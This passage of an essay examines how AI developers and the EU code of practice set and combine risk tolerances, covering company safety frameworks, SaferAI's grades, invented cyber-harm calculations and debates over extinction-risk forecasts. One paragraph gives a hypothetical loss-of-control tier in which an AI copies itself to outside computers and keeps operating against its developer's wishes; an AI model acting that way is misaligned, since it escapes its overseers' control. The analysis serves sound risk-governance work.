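| Cyberattacks | $75 million a year | No | Acceptable |
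| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Probability very low, severity catastrophic | No | Acceptable |
| Harmful manipulation | Moderate | No | Acceptable |
| Loss of control | Low | No | Acceptable |

The code allows all these formats and doesn't require a company to use the same one for every risk. But nobody can add up estimates given in these formats. If "catastrophic" means 100,000 deaths, the second row represents ten expected deaths a year when "very low" means one chance in 10,000 a year, but only a tenth of a death when it means one in a million. This risk could be the largest of the four, and its wording allows a hundredfold difference in expected deaths.

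The developer still has to reach an overall conclusion. It could argue that the total is acceptable because every part is, but risks that each pass their own limit can still add up to too much. It could try to show that all four risks are so far below their limits that the sum doesn't matter, which would require at least rough numbers. Or it could ask a committee to judge the four findings as a whole. The committee could notice that a single way around the model's safeguards would increase several of the risks at once, but outsiders would struggle to check how much weight the committee gave this.

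Without a standard method, the AI Office has to assess each company's reasoning individually. The experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and to review the code regularly, for example every two years. A review would be a chance to add a method for judging overall risk, if someone develops a good one.

### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

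Companies set out their own rules in documents usually called safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies. The team works at SaferAI, which also developed the cyber risk models described earlier.

OpenAI's framework has two main levels of capability, High and Critical, and each requires particular safeguards. Some thresholds include numbers. For example, one threshold for AI that improves itself applies when AI produces a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024. AI must also keep up this pace for several months. This threshold sets a precise limit on the speed of AI research, but it doesn't indicate how much harm would follow.

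OpenAI also defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Its definition is consistent with tolerating a 1% annual chance of losing $200 billion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion a year, or a 0.01% chance, which is an expected loss of $20 million a year. Under the framework, the company's leadership makes the final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards.

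Anthropic's framework of May 2025 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. For misuse, the third level required that people with realistic access and resources be "highly unlikely", which it did not quantify, to consistently get information from the model that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this framework with a version that moved away from the company's commitment to pause unilaterally.

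Google DeepMind's framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. It also covers AI that might reason about how to undermine human control, but sets no criteria for accepting that risk because Google DeepMind considers its thresholds for it exploratory. The company assesses risk "holistically" and balances safety with innovation, but doesn't explain how it does either.

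Its thresholds have also become less numerical. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI substantially speeding up AI research. The next version referred only to "historical rates". If nobody knows where the danger begins, a precise threshold can give a false impression of certainty, but a vague one makes it harder to tell whether a model has crossed it.

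All three frameworks let the company consider what its competitors are doing. Anthropic's 2025 framework, for example, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another company had released a similarly dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Anthropic promised that if it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act. Anthropic thereby at least recognised that many small additions can produce a large total, although it would still be adding to that total.

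Managers who consider all the evidence together can include findings that don't fit a formula, such as a worrying result in a test designed for something else. They may also decide that a release is too risky even though it hasn't crossed any threshold. But two companies could follow nearly identical procedures and accept very different amounts of risk without anyone outside knowing.

### Grading companies on their risk tolerance

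Stelling and colleagues graded each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if the company doesn't mention a criterion to 100% if it meets the criterion as well as possible. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. The median was 18%. These figures are from a 2026 revision of the study, which still assesses Anthropic's older framework.

Three of the criteria concern how a company expresses its risk tolerance. The first is whether the company describes the most risk it will accept, even if only in words. The second is whether it attaches a probability to that description. The third is whether it gives numbers for both the probability and the severity.

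| Company | Describes a tolerance | Adds a probability | Gives numbers for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere, Google DeepMind, Naver, NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even the scores of 10% in the middle column are generous. Meta received its score for saying it hopes to encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. OpenAI and Magic received theirs for partly quantifying severe harm. xAI gave a figure for harm from misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. None of these last three companies gave a probability for the harm.

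Companies were much better at describing who decides. Six of the 12 scored 75% on their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead, and Anthropic and OpenAI also scored 75% on collecting information about risk and reporting it to senior managers and the board. A board may therefore receive all the findings in one document even though no one has combined them into one estimate.

Developers that use numbers to assess risk don't always define a risk tolerance. NVIDIA calculates risk scores by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but it scored only 10% for describing how much risk it would accept. Its risk scores help it rank risks, but a ranking can't show whether the highest risk is acceptable.

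SaferAI's own standard would not produce a limit on total risk either. Stelling and colleagues' example of a good tolerance is less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. A company can get full marks by setting a tolerance like this for each kind of risk, without limiting the combined risk. The example also allows a 0.9% annual chance of losing $100 billion, which is an expected loss of $900 million a year. Limiting expected harm would require adding stricter probabilities for larger losses.

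The grades measure what companies publish, so a company with a carefully calculated internal limit would get 0% if it kept the limit secret. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that grading involves judgement and that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. The criteria reflect SaferAI's view of good risk management, so someone who thinks AI risks can't yet be quantified might not see a zero in the last column as a failure.

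A company may also have legal reasons to avoid numbers. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. It would be easier to prove that a company had broken a limit of $100 million a year than a promise to keep risk "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues think companies should accept this legal risk, since the point of publishing a framework is to let others hold them to it.

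Copying other companies would help an AI developer less with setting a risk tolerance than with other areas. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, but only 23% for risk tolerance, because nobody in the industry has published a good example to copy.

### Using a risk limit directly or indirectly

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways a company could use a limit on risk. The direct way is to estimate the risk of a particular release and compare it with the limit. The indirect way is to work out in advance which capabilities would push the risk above the limit and set capability thresholds there, so that the company only has to test the model's capabilities before each release.

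Suppose the developer uses risk models to estimate that an AI model able to solve the 20 easiest tasks on a hacking benchmark would add $60 million of harm a year. One that could solve 25 would add $100 million, and one that could solve 30 would add $160 million. If the developer's limit is $100 million a year, it sets its threshold at 25 tasks and requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves more. If its next model solves 22, the developer can release it without a new estimate of harm.

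This has practical advantages. The test takes the developer much less time than consulting a panel of experts, and the result is less uncertain than an estimate of harm. The difficult argument about numbers also happens earlier, when less money depends on the answer. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought companies setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely it was to do so. Estimating the risk would help them avoid unnecessarily strict thresholds.

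But the threshold is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If more criminals start using AI, 25 tasks could correspond to $180 million of harm without any change in the benchmark score. The threshold also lets the three cyber scenarios use up the whole $100 million, so a developer that wanted to cap its total risk would first have to divide that limit among capabilities.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits indirectly, and possibly directly, but they don't think either use should settle a decision while risk estimates are so unreliable. Exceeding a limit could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to stop the release. It could also trigger more thorough testing, perhaps by outsiders. A company might keep a capability threshold that seems too loose given its risk estimates, if the capability is very beneficial or there are good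 reasons to distrust the estimates.

That last option lets a company decide what risk is acceptable after it has seen the estimate, which a limit is supposed to prevent. A company can nearly always find reasons to distrust an estimate it dislikes. Requiring it to tell a regulator when it overrides an estimate would reduce the problem, because a company that overrode the estimate for every release would soon have to explain why.

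Koessler and colleagues also suggest making it harder for experts to steer an estimate below the limit. For a biological attack, a company could ask separate groups of experts about having the idea, acquiring the materials, producing more, preparing the weapon and releasing it. An expert who sees only one stage would have less control over the final estimate, but somebody still has to choose the stages and combine the answers.

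Another option is to set two limits. In the UK nuclear industry, an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In many industries, companies must reduce a risk between two such limits until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Suppose the developer's upper limit is $100 million a year and its lower limit is $10 million. With a total of either $40 million or $75 million, it would have to keep looking for worthwhile safeguards, so the exact total would matter less than with a single limit, except near the two limits.

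Two of the three authors have since worked on related projects. Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU code. The code requires capability tiers and makes risk estimates an optional part of them, which is close to what he and his co-authors had recommended for companies. Jonas Schuett contributed to a 2025 memo that gives numerical estimates a larger role.

### Where numbers should give way to descriptions

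*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) is a memo that followed a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It proposes sorting AI systems into categories by expected harm, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", and deciding beforehand which safeguards each category needs. It recommends that risk managers use numerical estimates where possible, described scenarios where not, and capabilities alone only if neither works. The EU code instead uses capabilities as the basis and risk estimates as an optional addition.

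Caputo and colleagues consider cyberattacks the best candidate for quantification. Analysts have long measured cyber risk, so they can compare AI's effects with an existing baseline. Organisations already report many incidents. AI will probably break into poorly protected systems before well-protected ones, so smaller losses should give some warning of larger ones and help analysts correct their models.

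They think numbers would work badly for loss of control, because the possible outcomes vary so much that the severity of the harm is hard to estimate. They hope research will eventually change this. Damage to fundamental rights or to the quality of public information seems different to them, because it may be qualitative by nature.

For such risks, the group suggests choosing a set of representative scenarios, then placing a scenario that happens in full in the highest tier and partial versions in lower tiers. To take a hypothetical example of loss of control, the highest tier might be an AI system that copies itself to outside computers and keeps operating against its developer's wishes. A system that tried this in a test but failed would fall in a lower tier. A developer could use the tiers to decide when to add safeguards, even if nobody could say how likely the full scenario was.

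But the developer couldn't add such a tier to its $75 million a year for cyberattacks. If it reported only the dollar figure, it could leave out its largest risk because that risk was the hardest to measure.

Numerical tiers also allow what Caputo and colleagues call a risk budget. A developer would estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk and what it costs, then choose any combination that brings the system into an acceptable tier. This could encourage companies to invent cheaper safeguards. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards in each tier whatever they cost, which may be better if the regulator doesn't trust companies' estimates.

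The group also thought that looking at one company at a time misses part of the problem, because "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively". If companies use different definitions and methods, a government can't work out the overall level of risk or which systems contribute most to it. It could also miss harm caused by systems from different companies interacting. Common standards would help, and so would information that companies don't have, such as which groups want to carry out an attack and how capable they are. A government may know much more about this than an AI developer does.

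### Who would choose the number

Neither the EU code nor any of the 12 frameworks in SaferAI's study includes a numerical limit on the probability and severity of harm. Under the code, companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Caputo et al. and Koessler et al. both think governments would have more legitimacy than companies to judge how much risk the public should bear.

Risk limits from other industries would give a government a starting point, but not a single answer. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators limit any one person's annual risk of death to one in a million, often because they copied the figure from each other. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, the limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. A government that copied the strictest of these for AI would tolerate 100,000 times less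 risk than one that copied the loosest.

It could instead weigh harms against benefits, which few regulators seem to have done systematically. Maritime regulators are an exception. They started with aviation, which has good data and an excellent safety record, and used companies' revenue to measure its benefit per death. They then applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work well for AI, because many of its possible benefits, such as fundamental scientific discoveries, might never show up in a developer's revenue.

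## What scenario-level analysis loses and what it keeps

When an AI developer judges each kind of risk separately, nobody has to ask how dealing with one risk affects the others. The narrower the scenarios, the more of these effects are left out of every model. But some decisions need only a comparison, and scenario models can support those without a figure for total risk.

### Attackers who switch

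An analyst who models one kind of attack can estimate how much a safeguard would reduce it. But if that attack stops working, criminals may try another, much as the Cl0p gang has moved from encrypting files towards simply stealing them. In a cyber risk model that Paté-Cornell describes, attackers choose targets based on what they want, how hard each system is to penetrate and what countermeasures its owners have taken.

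In the invented example, the release adds $40 million a year through ransomware. Suppose this comes from 80 groups that each add $500,000. The developer installs a safeguard that makes the model useless for ransomware. Half the groups give up, and the other 40 use the model to steal customer data for extortion, each adding $300,000.

| Scenario | Before the safeguard | Predicted afterwards | Actual harm afterwards |
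|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | $40 million | $0 | $0 |
| Payment fraud | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Data theft | $10 million | $10 million | $22 million |
| Total | $75 million | $35 million | $47 million |

The safeguard prevents $28 million of harm, 30% less than the ransomware model predicts. A separate model of data theft doesn't correct this overestimate, because the number of attackers in that model is a fixed input.

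The total could even rise, because criminals choose the attack that pays them best, which may not be the one that costs victims most. If data theft earned these groups less than ransomware but cost each group's victims $1.1 million a year, the 40 that switched would add $44 million, more than all 80 had added through ransomware.

Attackers may also switch because AI brings a more valuable target within reach. SaferAI's team looked for this by modelling ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure facilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports no clear sign of switching for ransomware, where the number of groups attacking large companies hardly rose. For infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more at large facilities than at small ones, but successful attacks rose less. Because the team estimated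 each scenario separately, even a clear result would not have shown whether the extra attackers had left smaller targets or were new to crime.

One remedy is to model the attackers' choices directly. Paté-Cornell cites an analysis of a conflict on the Philippine island of Mindanao that modeled the moves open to the insurgents and the government, and how each side's actions influenced the other's. Such an analysis requires knowing each side's strategies, means and preferences. An AI developer would need to know these for every group that might misuse its model, including groups that have not formed yet.

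### More attackers and better defences

Even if nobody switches, the number of attacks depends on how profitable they are. Suppose each attempt costs a gang $4,000 and a successful one earns it $100,000. At a 5% success rate, the gang makes an average profit of $1,000 per attempt. If AI doubles the success rate to 10%, the average profit rises sixfold to $6,000, so gangs may make many more attempts.

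Defenders' responses have the opposite effect. If the higher profits double the number of attempts, and companies then improve their security and cut the success rate to 6%, successful attacks will be 2.4 times as common as before AI. Counting only the higher success rate would give a factor of 2, and adding the extra attempts but not the defenders' response would give 4.

The cyber models hold defences fixed because the team expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That is a fair simplification for a forecast of the next few months, but less so for a release whose effects may last for years. The time defenders take to adapt will also vary between scenarios. A bank may respond within weeks, while a small water company may take years to replace its equipment. Holding defences fixed could therefore distort the ranking of scenarios as well as the estimated harm.

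Better defences also cost money. If a release leads companies to spend an extra $30 million a year on security and their losses from attacks stay the same, a risk model that counts only those losses will show no added harm.

### Harms that make other harms worse

Separate models can also miss effects that cross from one kind of risk to another. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, treats the economy, politics and the military as connected systems. A disturbance in one can spread to the others and return stronger. For example, a government that uses AI to watch its citizens may provoke resistance, respond with more surveillance and so weaken its democratic institutions.

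A simpler invented case shows how this affects a calculation. An attack on a power grid costs $100 million if people trust official instructions and $150 million if they don't. A new AI model raises the annual chance of an attack from 2% to 3%. It also makes false news more convincing, which raises the chance of distrust from 10% to 50%. The expected harm from attacks rises from $2.1 million to $3.75 million a year, an increase of $1.65 million. A cyber team that assumes public trust stays the same would report an increase of $1.05 million, and a team studying false news might not consider power cuts at all.

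Kasirzadeh uses connections like these to distinguish two types of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity cannot recover. In the decisive type, a sudden large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI pursuing a destructive goal, causes the catastrophe. In the accumulative type, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event triggers a collapse. That event can be modest enough that a healthier society would have survived it. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where individual emissions seem minor but together can do irreversible damage.

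Lists of scenarios handle the accumulative type badly. For example, a country might be able to absorb a shock of up to $500 billion without lasting damage, but lose 5% of its remaining capacity each year because of AI-enabled fraud, false news and unemployment. A $200 billion shock would do no lasting damage in the first year but could cause a collapse after 18 years. An analyst who studied the shock under today's conditions would call it survivable, and another who studied a single year's disruptions would find only a modest loss. Adding their estimates would not reveal the collapse, because neither analyst tracked how much capacity the country had left.

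Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment reinforce each other. This makes the path easier to understand but includes no estimate of how likely it is, so nobody can say how much a total would rise if analysts could include it.

### Comparing safeguards without knowing the total

Some decisions don't need the total. Let M be the expected harm in the modelled scenarios and U the expected harm in everything else. If a developer is choosing between safeguards A and B, and neither affects U, the difference between them is

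(M with A + U) − (M with B + U) = (M with A) − (M with B)

The unmodelled harm cancels when a developer compares two safeguards. Suppose safeguard A would cut ransomware harm by $20 million a year, safeguard B would cut payment fraud by $10 million a year, and they cost the same. A is better by $10 million a year whether the unmodelled harm is $5 million or $5 billion. To check the release against a $100 million limit, though, the developer has to know whether the modelled and unmodelled harm together (M + U) are below $100 million, so the size of U matters.

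Scenario models are more useful than their limited coverage suggests. Paté-Cornell values quantitative analysis largely for decisions at the margin, such as whether one more day or another million dollars would noticeably reduce a risk. An analyst can answer such questions about a well-understood part of a system without an exact risk figure for the whole system.

Some errors cancel too. If the same experts overestimate both effects by a factor of four, A really prevents $5 million and B prevents $2.5 million, so A is still better. But the overestimate could still lead the developer to install A when it isn't worth the money. If A costs $8 million a year, it looks worthwhile at the estimated $20 million, but it costs more than the $5 million it really prevents.

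The unmodelled harm cancels only if neither safeguard affects it, which is often doubtful. Suppose A is a filter that recognises requests for help with ransomware, while B checks the identity of every new user. B might also prevent 10% of the unmodelled harm. It would then be the better choice if that harm exceeded $100 million, so the developer would need to know roughly how large it was. The same problem arises when criminals switch attacks, because a narrow filter may push them into unmodelled ones.

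The cancellation is also exact only for expected harm. If the developer mainly wants to avoid a year with more than $1 billion of damage, the value of preventing $20 million depends on how close the damage from everything else is to $1 billion.

### What the cyber models found

SaferAI's results are mostly comparisons of this kind. Compared with a world without useful AI, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, all except espionage and ransomware against large companies. The largest proportional rise was in invoice fraud by amateurs. The reason given by the simulated experts was that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients. Across the nine scenarios, the team found no clear link between the attackers' skill and how much AI helped them.

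The team also calculated how much each of the four main factors contributed to the change. Because the factors multiply, it measured their contributions on a logarithmic scale, where they can be added. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, damage would rise eightfold. The team would attribute a third of that rise to the number of attackers and two thirds to their chance of success.

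No single factor dominated, and one that mattered most in one scenario could matter little in another, or even reduce the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought attacking more often would make criminals easier for police to detect. If these results are right, a safeguard that only stops newcomers or only makes attacks less successful would leave much of the added risk in place.

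In the ransomware scenario that human experts estimated, attackers without AI found it harder to gain administrator rights than to spread to other machines. With the best AI of late 2025, spreading became the harder step, because AI helped much more with gaining administrator rights. A security team that had studied only past attacks might therefore strengthen the wrong part of its network.

But the reversal is weak evidence. The baseline's central estimates were a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights and a 65% chance of spreading, which would make spreading the greater obstacle even without AI. SaferAI's calculation presumably also reflects the ranges around those estimates. The two figures are so close that a small change in either could reverse their order.

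The team calls its results illustrative and says they shouldn't be the basis for decisions without further validation, but thinks they can help with "relative and directional analysis", such as deciding which risks to deal with first. This is reasonable if the errors are similar across scenarios. But the simulated experts' narrow ranges lowered some estimates more than others, which can change how the scenarios rank by risk. Without that error, the team might have found that AI raised the risk in more than seven scenarios.

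### What a single total hides

Even a perfectly accurate total would leave out information that a decision-maker needs. The table below compares two invented releases with the same expected annual harm.

| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in a year | $60 million or $100 million, equally likely | Nothing (99.2%) or $10 billion (0.8%) |
| Expected annual harm | $80 million | $80 million |
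| Chance of more than $1 billion in a year | 0% | 0.8% |
| Chance of no harm in ten years | 0% | 92% |

A government could plan for A by requiring the developer to pay compensation each year, but few developers could pay for a bad year under B. If a risk-averse decision-maker counted every dollar of damage above $1 billion twice, A would still count as $80 million a year, but B would count as $152 million. Paté-Cornell argues that analysts should report the extremes even if they look improbable, and that anyone who chooses to ignore a rare but grave event should do so explicitly.

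The two releases also differ in how quickly people could discover a mistake in the estimate. If A's true harm were ten times the estimate, people would probably notice from the first year's losses. If B's annual chance of disaster were 8% instead of 0.8%, there would still be a 43% chance of going ten years without a disaster.

The total also doesn't show who bears the harm. The same $80 million could be a loss of $10 for each of eight million bank customers or $80,000 for each of 1,000 pensioners. The bank customers might barely notice, while many of the pensioners could lose their savings. The developer's customers might gain from the released system while people who never use it suffer most of the losses.

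A total also doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, write a probability as P(A | K), where A is the event and K is the knowledge behind the estimate. They point out that P(A | K₁) can equal P(A | K₂) even if K₁ includes reliable models and plenty of data, and K₂ consists mainly of strong assumptions. An analyst could estimate a 10% chance of a major fraud after studying years of bank records, and a 10% chance of a new kind of cyberattack after looking at one benchmark. More research would probably change the second estimate much more than the first.

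### The case for seeking a total anyway

Despite these problems, the assumptions behind a calculated total are often easier to see than those behind the judgement that would replace it. Paté-Cornell says that qualitative assessments tend to mix facts with the assessors' preferences. A manager who calls a risk "moderate" does not have to say how many attackers there are, how often they succeed or how much harm the company is willing to accept. An estimate of $40 million requires someone to write down the number of attackers and their success rate, which outsiders can then challenge.

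Numbers also make limits easier to enforce. In nuclear power, regulators can compare a plant's calculated frequency of core damage with a benchmark of once in 10,000 years of operation. The plant's owner can dispute the calculation, but not that once in 1,000 years exceeds the benchmark.

Some of these advantages don't require a total. Outsiders can check a single scenario just as well, and probably better, since a total may include a large allowance for missing scenarios that is mostly guesswork. But a total does close the loophole of splitting scenarios, and it requires a company to state how much harm it thinks lies outside its models. That figure may be poor, but a company that omits it is in effect treating that harm as zero when it compares its estimates with a limit.

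### Probabilities that nobody can check

The best-known argument against this kind of quantification concerns human extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction risk from AI.

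A forecaster can estimate a risk from records of similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. A forecaster can also reason from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third way to estimate a risk is to rely on the forecaster's record of being right about other things.

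Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's good record doesn't help with very rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

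They also point to disagreement among serious forecasters, which persisted in a 2022 tournament even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the specialist forecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower than that.

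Narayanan and Kapoor object specifically to using extinction forecasts in public policy, where a government has to justify restricting people's freedom. They accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and they support forecasting AI's economic effects. Ransomware losses are closer to car accidents than to extinction, since there are at least some records of them. Their argument therefore largely doesn't apply to the developer's $75 million.

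Including a catastrophe can make the total much more uncertain. Suppose the developer adds an event that would cost $10 trillion, and experts put its annual chance anywhere from one in a million to one in 10,000. This adds between $10 million and $1 billion a year to the $75 million from the three cyber scenarios, so the total is between $85 million and $1.075 billion. The cyber estimates would then hardly affect whether the total is within the risk tolerance. Reporting the catastrophe separately would keep those estimates useful, but the developer would still have to decide what to do about the catastrophe.

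A reader commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. They disagree largely about who should bear the burden of proof, and a better forecast wouldn't settle that. By releasing a system, a developer would impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, so declining to estimate that risk is not a neutral choice.

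### Reporting the strength of the evidence

Flage and colleagues raise a different objection. They would keep probabilities, but they want analysts to also report the knowledge behind each one. They contrast this with the view that "probability is perfect", whose supporters include the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Anthony O'Hagan. On that view, a single probability can express any amount of uncertainty, and people who struggle to choose one need better methods for measuring their own beliefs.

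Flage and colleagues accept that a single probability may be enough if the person who estimates the risk also makes the decision, since that person already knows how good the evidence is. But a board or regulator usually gets its estimates from someone else, and from a total alone it can't tell whether the analysts had ten years of data or one afternoon's discussion.

Experts can convey more of this information by reporting a range. Suppose they agree that a major attack has a 2% chance if few criminals adopt AI and a 12% chance if most do, but disagree about how many will. They could report 2% to 12% without settling the disagreement. But a range can be too wide to help with a decision, and Flage and colleagues concede that experts may find it no easier to agree on the two ends than on a single figure.

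Askeland, Flage and Aven (2017), in *Moving beyond probabilities*, consider the same problem in security. Many security experts avoid probabilities because they think nobody can determine meaningful ones. But an organisation deciding which building to protect first has to consider likelihood somehow. Askeland and colleagues discuss adding to each probability or range a judgement about the strength of the knowledge behind it.

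Aven's *representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* turns this into a two-part test, with food as the example. Food is safe if the probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge supporting that probability is strong enough. For the invented release, an estimate of $75 million would pass the first part because it is below the $100 million limit, but it could fail the second because the data behind it are thin.

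A developer could object that no new technology would ever pass, because strong knowledge comes from using it. A regulator could answer by allowing a small release first, with a lower limit and close monitoring. That works for harms that show up early and in small amounts, such as fraud, but it would reveal little about a rare catastrophe. A small release also isn't possible for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take the model back.
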